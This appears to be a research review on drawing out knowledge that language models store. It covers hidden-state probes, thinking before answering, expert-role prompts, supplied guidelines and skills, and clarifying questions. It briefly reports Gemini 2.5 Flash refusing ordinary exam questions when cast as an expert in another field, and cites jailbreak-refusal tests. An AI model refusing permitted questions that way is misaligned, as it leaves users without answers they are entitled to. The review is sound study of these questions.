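| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

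Gemma would usually answer "BMW", yet the probe ranks both correct answers first. It scores even the higher of the two below one half. A perfect K therefore means only that the correct answers ranked above the alternatives, which is a weaker claim than most people make when they say someone knows something.

The probe had a higher K than the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7, for instance, would be a 40% gap. Because K is a ranking score, a 40% gap doesn't mean that the models hold 40% more facts than they express.

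For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it. After 1,000 wrong answers in a row, the chance of a correct answer is below about 0.3% per attempt, with 95% confidence. A user who got the right answer once in several thousand attempts would still have to recognize it. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers by hand would have raised it to 32.0%.

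The gap shows that hidden states contain usable information about which answer is right, but it leaves open whether some prompt would make the model write that answer. The researchers had to supply the answer before the probe could select it. However, these models answered directly, and Calderon and colleagues suspect that models would express much apparently hidden knowledge in the right context. Any user can also get one of the output scores by asking the model whether a proposed answer is true. In every setting, this score ranked answers better than the model's probability of writing them, so a user with a list of candidates may do better by having the model check each one.

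### How much of the knowledge is hidden

Later researchers have questioned what probes reveal. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The model's output probabilities favoured "yes" over "no" by a wider margin for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. Most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was therefore already in the output probabilities, but a strong bias towards "yes" kept it from changing the answer. Four worked examples in the prompt removed the bias and raised accuracy from 50% to 82%.

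This is good news for prompting, but it doesn't explain the *Inside-Out* result. A uniform bias towards "true" would raise all the candidates' scores without changing their order, and K depends only on the order.

Another finding by Villuri and colleagues casts more doubt on the *Inside-Out* result. When models write free answers, ten visible features of the answer text predict correctness at least as well as a probe does. The *Inside-Out* probe learned from correct answers that were the model's first choice and wrong answers sampled at high randomness, so it may partly have learned what a typical first choice looks like.

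Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found in *Masked by Consensus* that, on standard tests, a model's own hidden states predict whether it will answer correctly no better than another model's do. Probes of hidden states may mostly detect how hard a question is. Question difficulty can't explain the gap in K either, since K compares answers to the same question. Ashuach and colleagues also suspect that agreement between models masks any private knowledge each one has. The gap is probably real, but its size depends on the method, and it was measured in models that are small by current standards.

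### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking before answering can help models recall facts, even though recalling who played bass in a band takes no deduction. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that thinking-trained models had stored but failed to recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. This difference is some evidence that the storage test measures something real. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

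Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched thinking on and off in the same models and identified two mechanisms by which it improves recall. The first is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on 1,000 difficult factual questions rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. Real thinking reached about 28%, so most of the gain for single answers apparently came from text without content. Using the sentence once helped less than repeating it, and beyond about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) more filler made results worse.

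The content of the model's thinking mattered more when the model had up to 100 attempts at each question. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and reached the right name, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statements that gave away the answer, put the remaining facts into the prompt and switched thinking off. The model was right again, whereas filler of the same length did not help. Recalled facts also helped more than filler across both question sets.

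A drawback of recalling related facts is that the model may invent them. On the difficult questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checked fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

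### Prompted and trained thinking

The large gains above come from models that developers trained to think before answering. Calderon and colleagues also tested models without that training, GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 family, by instructing them to reason first. GPT-4.1 improved modestly. The Gemma models with 4 billion or more weights became more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. The instruction seems to have made their guesses more varied. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the full benefit may require training, but note that the model families differ in other ways.

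In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared prompting and training more directly. On trivia questions, the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% with thinking suppressed and 60.1% with normal thinking. Adding "think step-by-step" raised the score to 61.2%, while training that rewarded correct trivia answers raised it to 70.0% without the added phrase. Across four thinking models and two sets of questions, the phrase had a small but real effect, adding 0.8 points on average.

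On a harder set of obscure facts, the model's score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1% after training, which could be chance. A model of that size has probably not stored most of those facts.

The best evidence that prompting alone can recover stored facts comes from a vocabulary test. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the matching words, then studied the words a model had missed in all 21 attempts. Telling the models to think step by step recovered 31 percentage points more of the English words than trying again did, but only 6 points more of the Chinese words. These were older models without built-in thinking, so the instruction had more room to help than it does in a model that thinks without being told to.

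A hint about the answer worked better still. One model answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism", but was right in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u". Across all six models, the correct first letter raised success on the missed English words from 11.2% to 61.6%, while a wrong letter lowered it to 4.8%. Xia and colleagues can't tell whether the letter helps the model retrieve the word or merely narrows the choice among words that fit the definition. Either way, a user who doesn't know the answer can't supply its first letter. The same sort of hint also did little outside vocabulary, recovering only 2.0% of 300 other facts.

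The models couldn't identify their own recall failures either. When Xia and colleagues let them report having a word on the tip of the tongue, the models did so about equally often for missed words they could recognise in a multiple-choice test and for missed words they could not. Asking a model whether it has unused knowledge is therefore a poor way to decide whether to try again.

### From encyclopedia facts to specialist work

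The facts in these studies don't support the conclusion that a model already holds 95% of what a professional needs and that the right prompt will get the model to recall it. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that even small models would have something to recall. They also excluded answers that change over time, which rules out current prices, staff and many rules. Their rare facts came from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, which are still public, edited text.

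The questions in *Inside-Out* were about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. They came from a collection published in 2021, so they covered nothing more recent. Neither study included private knowledge or was designed to sample rare professional knowledge.

The share of stored facts can be far lower in other tests. The models in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* lacked most of its rarely mentioned facts, while the strongest models here lacked only 2–5%. The two tests differ, but the contrast shows how much the result depends on which facts the researchers pick. *LUMOS* (2026) raises the related objection that studies of stored knowledge rarely check what a model saw in training. Outsiders can safely assume that a model was trained on Wikipedia, but they usually can't tell whether it was trained on a given trade manual or specialist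 journal.

Prompting is more likely to elicit specialist knowledge that is public and well organised. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tested models on the standard codes for diagnoses, medical procedures and drugs. Telling ordinary chat models to work down through the classification before answering narrowed the gap between them and models trained to reason. But the test used multiple-choice questions about published codes, so it did not measure whether models know how a particular clinic uses them.

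Looking something up can work better than recalling it, even when the material is public. In *mimeo* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 reported four experts' obscure positions better when it had access to their public writings than when it relied on memory.

Calderon and colleagues designed their procedure so that others could run it on specialist texts, and a professional can do a rough version by hand. The professional pastes in the opening of a published guideline, stopping just before a figure that the preceding text doesn't reveal, and has the model continue it several times with thinking and web search switched off. If the model usually gets the figure right, a later failure to produce it is probably a recall failure, and thinking may help. Otherwise, it is safer to put the figure in the prompt.

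## Naming an expert role compared with supplying expert knowledge

Typing "You are an expert" takes a second, while finding the right guideline and pasting it into a prompt may take an hour. Model developers have encouraged the hope that the role alone will make a model answer as an expert would. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) quotes three of their guides. Google's advises users to "assign a role", Anthropic's includes the template "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's suggests "You are a world-class Python developer".

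Naming an expert role in a prompt adds no expert knowledge to it. The role might still help, because models fail to recall some facts they have stored, and text by experts is more often right than text in general. A prompt that makes an expert's answer more likely could therefore make a correct answer more likely.

### Expert roles on exam questions

Basil and colleagues at Wharton's Generative AI Labs tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro. The GPQA Diamond questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and people with a doctorate in the relevant field get about 65% right. The MMLU-Pro questions cover engineering, law and chemistry and have ten options each. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, for a total of 4,950 answers per prompt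 on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

The expert prompts told the model it was "a world-class expert" in a field such as physics or law. Three other prompts gave it the role of a layperson, a young child, or "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to be a young child, which added 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of that model, which seems the most likely explanation.

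On MMLU-Pro, all five expert roles modestly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8). No expert role significantly helped any of the other five models, and nine comparisons showed a significant loss.

Low-knowledge roles did more consistent harm. For example, all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Expert roles in the wrong field could also do harm. When given the role of an expert in another field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials per question, usually because it supposedly lacked the relevant knowledge.

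The confidence intervals extend about six points either way, so the study could easily have missed a gain of two or three points. Every prompt, including the baseline without a role, also came with the system prompt "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The comparison therefore measures only the effect of adding a named field of expertise to a prompt that already calls the model intelligent.

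Roles did change the answers to individual questions, sometimes dramatically, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. This may be why so many people believe roles help. Someone who sees a role correct one answer has no reason to check how many others it would make wrong.

None of the six models is current. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the study, told the online magazine Knowledge at Wharton that people once expected roles to help a lot but "it matters less today". Meincke still finds them "immensely useful" for shaping the kind of response a model gives.

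### Roles that lowered accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a clearer loss. They tested small open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights, on MMLU, an older set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest roles, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with role descriptions about 150 tokens long.

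Roles had the opposite effect on refusals. On JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts that try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, a long description of a "safety monitor" raised the model's refusals from 42 to 56 of the 79 prompts (53.2% to 70.9%).

Hu and colleagues suggest that roles affect refusals and factual recall differently because models learn these abilities at different stages of training. A model learns facts in the first stage, and tone, format and refusal in later stages. A role might trigger the later-learned behaviour, which helps with refusals but interferes with recalling facts. They call this "a possible explanation" of the accuracy loss. Two findings support it. Both effects were larger with longer roles and in models whose training had emphasised system prompts.

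However, they did not test the explanation directly. Any long text placed before the question might lower accuracy, and they did not try unrelated text of the same length. They did try roles that were not matched to the subject, and these also lowered accuracy. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 58.4% with both unmatched roles and matched experts. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell more with the unmatched roles than with the matched ones.

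The results by subject raise further doubts. Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly the same in science and the humanities with a matched expert role as with no role. Its whole loss came from the social sciences and a group of miscellaneous subjects, for which Hu and colleagues had no expert and instead used a description of a "genuinely helpful assistant". (The paper's text reports a loss in all four subject groups.) With the same description, Llama-3.1-8B's score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A model that had only lost access to its knowledge should do no worse than guessing. The researchers scored each answer by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the role may have made the model favour one letter regardless of the question.

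The safety result is easier to believe but less surprising, because the long description includes maintaining "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which is close to an instruction to refuse. The sentence "You are a safety monitor" alone raised refusals by only 8.9 points. All the safety tests used harmful or suspect requests, so we can't tell from them whether the role also makes a model refuse harmless ones.

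Hu and colleagues also built PRISM, a small trained add-on that imitates the effect of a role only on requests where the role seems to help. With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B kept its full accuracy on MMLU and refused an average of 63.7% of harmful requests across three tests, up from 60.3%. Matched role prompts had raised refusals further, to 67.3%, but lowered accuracy.

### More depth, less obedience

Multiple-choice questions give a role little room to help, since only the chosen option counts. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at longer answers from eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected real requests in which users had assigned a role, then removed the role from a copy of each. Both versions included rules that a program could check, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase.

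With the role, the share of answers that obeyed every rule fell by 17 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. This fits poorly with Hu and colleagues' explanation, because if a role switched on instruction-following, models should have obeyed explicit instructions more often. The two studies used different models and measures, but Ji and colleagues' result holds for all eight models and doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

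Roles did raise scores for expert depth in seven of the eight models, by 7.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 18 to 20 points for four Qwen models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed practically no change. For example, one request was for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With "as a data scientist" added, the answer also included a warning that aggressive fluid treatment, which is standard for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The model had evidently stored this information but omitted it without the role, so a role can elicit implicit knowledge.

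Greater depth doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. Whether roles appeared to make answers more correct depended on which model judged them. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a similar split when GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions. On a five-point scale, a generic expert role raised depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. The role helped very slightly with requests for advice, but it lowered the average score for conceptual questions, such as how interest rates affect inflation, from 4.44 to 4.33.

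### Putting an expert's method into the prompt

The alternative to naming an expert role is to write what the expert knows into the prompt. *Integrating Chemistry Knowledge in Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this with GPT-3.5. It compared five kinds of prompt on 1,280 questions about the properties of 40 small molecules, 40 enzymes and 40 crystals.

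| Prompt | What the model received besides the question |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing |
| Few-shot | Example questions with answers |
| Expert role | Instructions to act as an expert in the field |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step" |
| Domain knowledge | Several expert roles, each with worked examples of a specialist's reasoning, followed by a majority vote |

The domain-knowledge prompts did clearly better on nearly all the tasks about molecules and crystals and on more than half of those about enzymes. In the best cases they more than doubled the score. They helped most when the model had to reason from several properties, such as when judging whether a molecule could work as a drug. They showed no obvious advantage on the number of amino acids in an enzyme, which makes sense because an example of how a chemist reasons doesn't contain that number.

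The winning prompt combines expert knowledge with roles, examples and voting, and Liu and colleagues did not test it with one of these parts removed. Their experiment shows that the full combination beats simpler prompts, but not how much of the gain came from the chemical knowledge. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of the field, adds that the set of molecules and tasks was small and that the method may not work for other properties.

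*SkillsBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison with newer systems. It tests agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and gives them "skills", which are folders of written guidance for a kind of task. In one condition, people curated the skills. In another, the agent wrote its own, and a fresh session of the same agent then used them. Both conditions used the same format, so the comparison isolates the content of the guidance.

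The curated skills raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points over no skills, across three combinations of model and software. The skills the agents wrote themselves lowered success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-6 Luna, which succeeded on 45.5% of attempts without skills, 42.9% with its own and 56.4% with curated ones. The curated skills beat the model's own in all eight fields tested.

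Asking a model to write a full guide is a much more thorough way to elicit its knowledge than assigning it a role. Its failure here suggests that the curated guidance contained something the agents lacked or could not produce on request. Another possibility is that writing the guide interfered with the task. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests investment tasks, gives this as one reason for the weak results of self-written skills, because its agents had to write the guidance, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns. In *SkillsBench*, agents wrote the guidance in a separate session, so a lack of turns is a less likely cause there.

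Models can still write good guidance. A system that repeatedly improved the skills automatically reached 60.7% with GPT-6 Luna, higher than the score with human-curated skills. The problem seems to be more a lack of testing than the fact that a model wrote the guidance.

### Advice for a maths tutor

Supplied advice can also help when the model already knows most of it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a primary-school pupil made a mistake in maths. Each came with replies from a novice tutor and an expert teacher. GPT-4o wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow, and the researchers put these steps into a new prompt for replying to mistakes in 122 other conversations. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded.

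For comparison, the researchers replaced the steps with other advice or left them out. The advice derived from conversations had the highest average score, and the table shows how far below it each alternative scored.

| Advice in the prompt | Points below conversation-derived advice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 0.28 |
| Drawn up from interviews with expert tutors | 0.25 |
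| Tips on teaching writing (two sets) | 0.59 and 0.26 |
| The same tips with maths terms swapped in | 0.39 and 0.21 |
| General tutoring tips (two sets) | No significant difference |

The prompt told GPT-4o to imagine it was an expert maths teacher, apparently even when it included no advice. The first row therefore measures what advice adds to a role. The rows on writing show that advice for the wrong subject is worse, even with "writing" changed to "problem-solving".

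But general tutoring tips copied from two public web pages did about as well as advice distilled from hundreds of expert replies, partly because warmth and a human tone make up two thirds of the total score. On usefulness alone, the distilled advice was ahead by 0.40 and 0.60 points, while the general tips did at least as well on caring. When Cho and colleagues repeated the test with all 420 available conversations, the distilled advice beat both sets of general tips overall. Knowledge specific to maths tutoring seems to help, but much of the benefit came from general advice that is easy to find.

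More surprisingly, GPT-4o's own advice, written without seeing any conversations, raised the score by 0.43 points over no advice, about as much as the experts' advice did. All the content came from the model, so this was successful elicitation. It probably worked here and failed in *SkillsBench* because GPT-4o could already tutor but had not identified the kind of reply the researchers wanted. In the paper's example, the reply without advice gives away the answer, while the scoring instructions define a useful reply as one that guides pupils to correct themselves. Almost any sensible page about tutoring would prompt the model to give that kind of guidance.

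The same model wrote the advice, used it and marked the results, which is a weakness, but the main findings held when Grok did the marking and when two Claude models did all three jobs. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of the replies. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). None of the advice helped Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model.

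### Naming a guideline and attaching it

In medicine, a prompt can refer to specific knowledge by naming a guideline without including its contents. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026), Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues wrote 30 fictitious cases in which an American guideline recommends one brain or spine scan and a French, British, Canadian or pan-European guideline recommends something else. For example, when a stroke is suspected, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French practice favours early MRI.

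When the prompt contained only the case, DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3 and the French model Mistral Large each followed the American guideline in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers then added an instruction to use a named guideline, and tested it alone, with web search, and with the full guideline attached as a PDF. The table shows how often the models correctly followed the non-American guidelines.

| Model | Guideline named | Named, with web search | Named, with full text attached |
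|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| o3 | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Large | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

At most three of the 30 cases followed the non-American approach without any instruction. Naming the guideline raised that number to between 9 and 11, and attaching the text raised it to between 24 and 27, so most of the improvement came from the text.

When the prompt named American guidelines, the models were correct much more often, 77% to 87% of the time. This mostly reflects their default, because they had chosen the American option 90% of the time when nobody asked for it. A hospital in Ohio could test such a prompt, find that it works and wrongly conclude that the model is consulting the guideline.

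One flaw is that the researchers tested the named guidelines through the developers' programming interfaces and the attached ones on the public chat websites, where the models may run with different settings. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the web-search tests also ran on the websites and DeepSeek still scored only 50%. The cases are also deliberately difficult, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday accuracy. And since these guidelines are public, the models may have learned parts of them but failed to recall them. The comparison isolates the benefit of having the text at hand, whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it.

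Telling the model that it is a medical professional is an even vaguer way to indicate what knowledge it should use. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, assigned models professional roles and asked them questions about a dental guideline. The roles changed the balance between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting statements. The direction of the change differed between models, and the change was sometimes for the worse.

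### Records that only one company has

A model may have read a French imaging guideline in training, but it can't have read a company's private records. *TILES* (Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao, 2026) separated these cases with 42 tasks about moving a large company's business software to a new system. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did each task with the prompt alone and again with the 25 best-matching passages from documents about that company's systems.

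| Where the answer can come from | Tasks | Gain from the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company's own systems | 14 | 64.3 points |
| Public documentation | 17 | 18.1 points |
| The prompt itself | 11 | 0.5 points |

The control prompts in the last row already contained everything needed, and the models scored about 96% on them without help. Extra text made no significant difference, so the graders were not simply rewarding longer or better-informed-sounding answers. This makes it much easier to attribute the 64-point gain to supplying the missing facts. Sriram and colleagues did not test an expert role or any other elicitation prompt, but no such instruction could have contained the company's records.

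The size of the gain deserves more caution. Tessera Labs built both the benchmark and the system it evaluates. All the tasks come from one customer, and no one else can rerun them because they are confidential. The documents were also well organised, so searching a typical company's files would probably help less.

Even in this tidy collection, supplying documents did not always help. On one group of tasks about manufacturing data, the supplied passages lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 98.8% to 90.8%, perhaps because they distracted a model that already knew the answers. In another test, an agent searched the documents itself and scored about 6% on one task, because a broad finance document kept ranking above the notes it needed. Moving the notes to a separate topic raised the score to about 72%. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that agents often don't open curated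 guidance even when it is directly available, and that they open it even less often when irrelevant documents are alongside it. For a short guideline, pasting the relevant passage into the prompt means the agent doesn't have to find or open it.

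## Recognising an ambiguous or incomplete question without asking about it

Pasting a document into the prompt doesn't help when only the user knows the missing detail. The model has to recognise that something is missing and ask. Studies that measure these two steps separately find that models recognise gaps much more often than they ask about them. But models also see gaps where there are none, so the recognition rates overstate how well they can tell when something is missing.

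### CLAM, an early procedure

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, used separate prompts to detect ambiguous questions and to ask about them. The first prompt showed a version of GPT-3 five trivia questions, each labelled as ambiguous or not, followed by the user's question. If the model gave the label "ambiguous" a high probability, a second prompt had it write a clarifying question. After the user replied, the model answered the original question.

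The test used 200 trivia questions and an incomplete copy of each. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" Another language model, which had the complete question, played the user and replied whenever the tested model asked a clarifying question. A correct answer earned 1 point, or 0.8 if the tested model had asked for clarification when the question was already complete.

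| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Answering without special instructions | 34.25 |
| Instruction to ask if the question is ambiguous or imprecise | 37.50 |
| Asking every time | 48.25 |
| CLAM | 54.40 |

With the plain instruction, the model never asked for clarification when a question was complete, but it rarely asked when a question was incomplete either. Asking every time worked much better. CLAM's lead over always asking came almost entirely from the penalty for needless questions. Without that penalty, CLAM scored 54.75 and always asking scored 53.50.

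Kuhn and colleagues found that models could detect ambiguous questions but didn't normally ask about them. They suspected this was because the training text contains few conversations with clarifying questions, whereas later researchers tend to blame training rewards. But Kuhn and colleagues' test made detection easy, because a reader can see that "she" could be anyone without knowing anything about actresses, and the labelled examples in the prompt had the same kind of gap.

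### The same questions, judged and answered

Many ambiguous questions look complete. "Who played Annie?" seems clear to anyone who doesn't know that different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. AmbigQA, a collection that Min and colleagues published in 2020, contains many such questions, along with clear questions and rewrites of the ambiguous ones that each specify a single reading.

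Su and Cardie gave ten models two tasks using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. In the first task, the models had to answer each question. In the second, they had to judge whether it was ambiguous, using a definition in the prompt. GPT-5 nano then checked the responses from the first task for answers, refusals and clarifying questions.

| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Difference in points | Ask rate, ambiguous questions | Ask rate, clear questions |
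|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 19.8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 11.1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 4.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
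| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Eight of the ten models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. But when the models were given the same questions to answer, seven of them answered more than 95% of the time, and the lowest rate was 86%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so just as readily for clear questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to ask where it was needed, and it asked about 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one.

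Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing". The "not showing" part is well supported, because the models asked so rarely that they must have answered nearly all the questions they could label as ambiguous. Telling the models to refuse ambiguous questions apparently made little difference. Su and Cardie report only accuracy for that setting, but the six OpenAI models' accuracy on ambiguous questions changed by at most 4 points, so these models can't have begun refusing many questions they used to get right.

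A direct answer can still serve the user well, for example by naming all three actresses. The marking scheme doesn't separate such answers from those that cover only one version, so the study can't show how often a model silently picked one. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models, which VagueBench covers, may ask at different rates.

### How much the models know

The evidence for the "knowing" half is much weaker. Qwen2.5-14B labelled 69.7% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 68.2% of the clear ones. For that model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B, the difference could be chance. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and called almost everything clear. Even the two best models were only about 24 percentage points more likely to label an ambiguous question as ambiguous than a clear one. Su and Cardie point out the bias towards "ambiguous", but it deserves more weight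 than they give it.

The prompt may have encouraged the bias. Its definition of ambiguity covered any question that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", and almost any question could be read that way. It also had the model give its verdict before listing the possible readings, so the model couldn't use the list to reach the verdict. A better prompt might have revealed more of the model's knowledge.

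The results on the rewrites show some sign of this. Qwen2.5-14B labelled 49.4% of them ambiguous, about 20 percentage points fewer than the originals. It responded to the added detail, even though it couldn't tell the ambiguous questions from the clear ones.

Some of the labels in AmbigQA are also doubtful. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. AmbigQA labels "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" ambiguous, but by this definition it isn't, because the peak, the state and the country are all correct answers. Lee and colleagues found 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but are clear by this standard.

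One of Su and Cardie's examples, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", has the same problem, since "Europe" and "the Western Front" are both correct answers. A model that calls such a question clear may be right. But wrong labels of this kind can't explain why Qwen2.5-14B called two thirds of the clear questions ambiguous.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for signs that three small open models recognise ambiguity by examining their hidden states. Their probes distinguished ambiguous AmbigQA questions from unambiguous rewrites with 91% to 95% accuracy, far better than the models in Su and Cardie's study did in their written responses. However, the rewrites nearly always add detail, such as "NBA" before "All-Star game", so a probe could score well by detecting specific wording even if the model had not considered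 a second reading.

The researchers also altered the models' hidden states while the models read ambiguous questions they had previously answered. With the strongest alteration, the models declined to answer or asked for clarification on 54% to 69% of the AmbigQA questions. This shows that something inside the models controls whether they answer, but not that it represents ambiguity. The researchers derived the alteration by comparing questions that a model had declined to answer or asked about with clear questions that it had answered, so the alteration may simply push a model towards not answering.

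### Why retrieved passages made questions rarer

Su and Cardie repeated both tasks with Wikipedia passages attached to each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

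Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. This is plausible, since a model given a passage that names an actress in the 1982 *Annie* can answer with her name and has no obvious reason to ask which version the user meant. In the judging task, the passages also made most models more likely to call a question clear, whether or not it was.

The detailed figures, however, suggest that the models judged the passages more than the wording of the questions. With passages, nine of the ten models became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the difference grew from 7 points to 25. But nine models also became worse at telling ambiguous questions from their own rewrites, which presumably came with the same passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, that difference shrank from 22 points to less than 1. If the passages mentioned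 several versions of *Annie*, even a question that named the year could look ambiguous.

### Mathematical problems with a missing premise or goal

Missing information is easier to establish in mathematics, where a problem usually either determines its answer or doesn't. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, had DeepSeek R1 rewrite problems from two existing collections, removing a premise from 823 and the goal from 488. One problem without a goal reads only "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." Three doctoral students checked 128 of the rewrites and disagreed with DeepSeek R1's verdict on five.

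Five reasoning models received each problem twice, once alone and once with an instruction to ask a clarifying question if they needed information and otherwise to answer. The table shows the range in how often the models asked, across all five models and both collections.

| Type of problem | Ask rate, problem alone | Ask rate with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Premise missing | 19–34% | 44–56% |
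| Goal missing | 3–35% | 35–58% |
| Complete | 0–4% | 0–8% |

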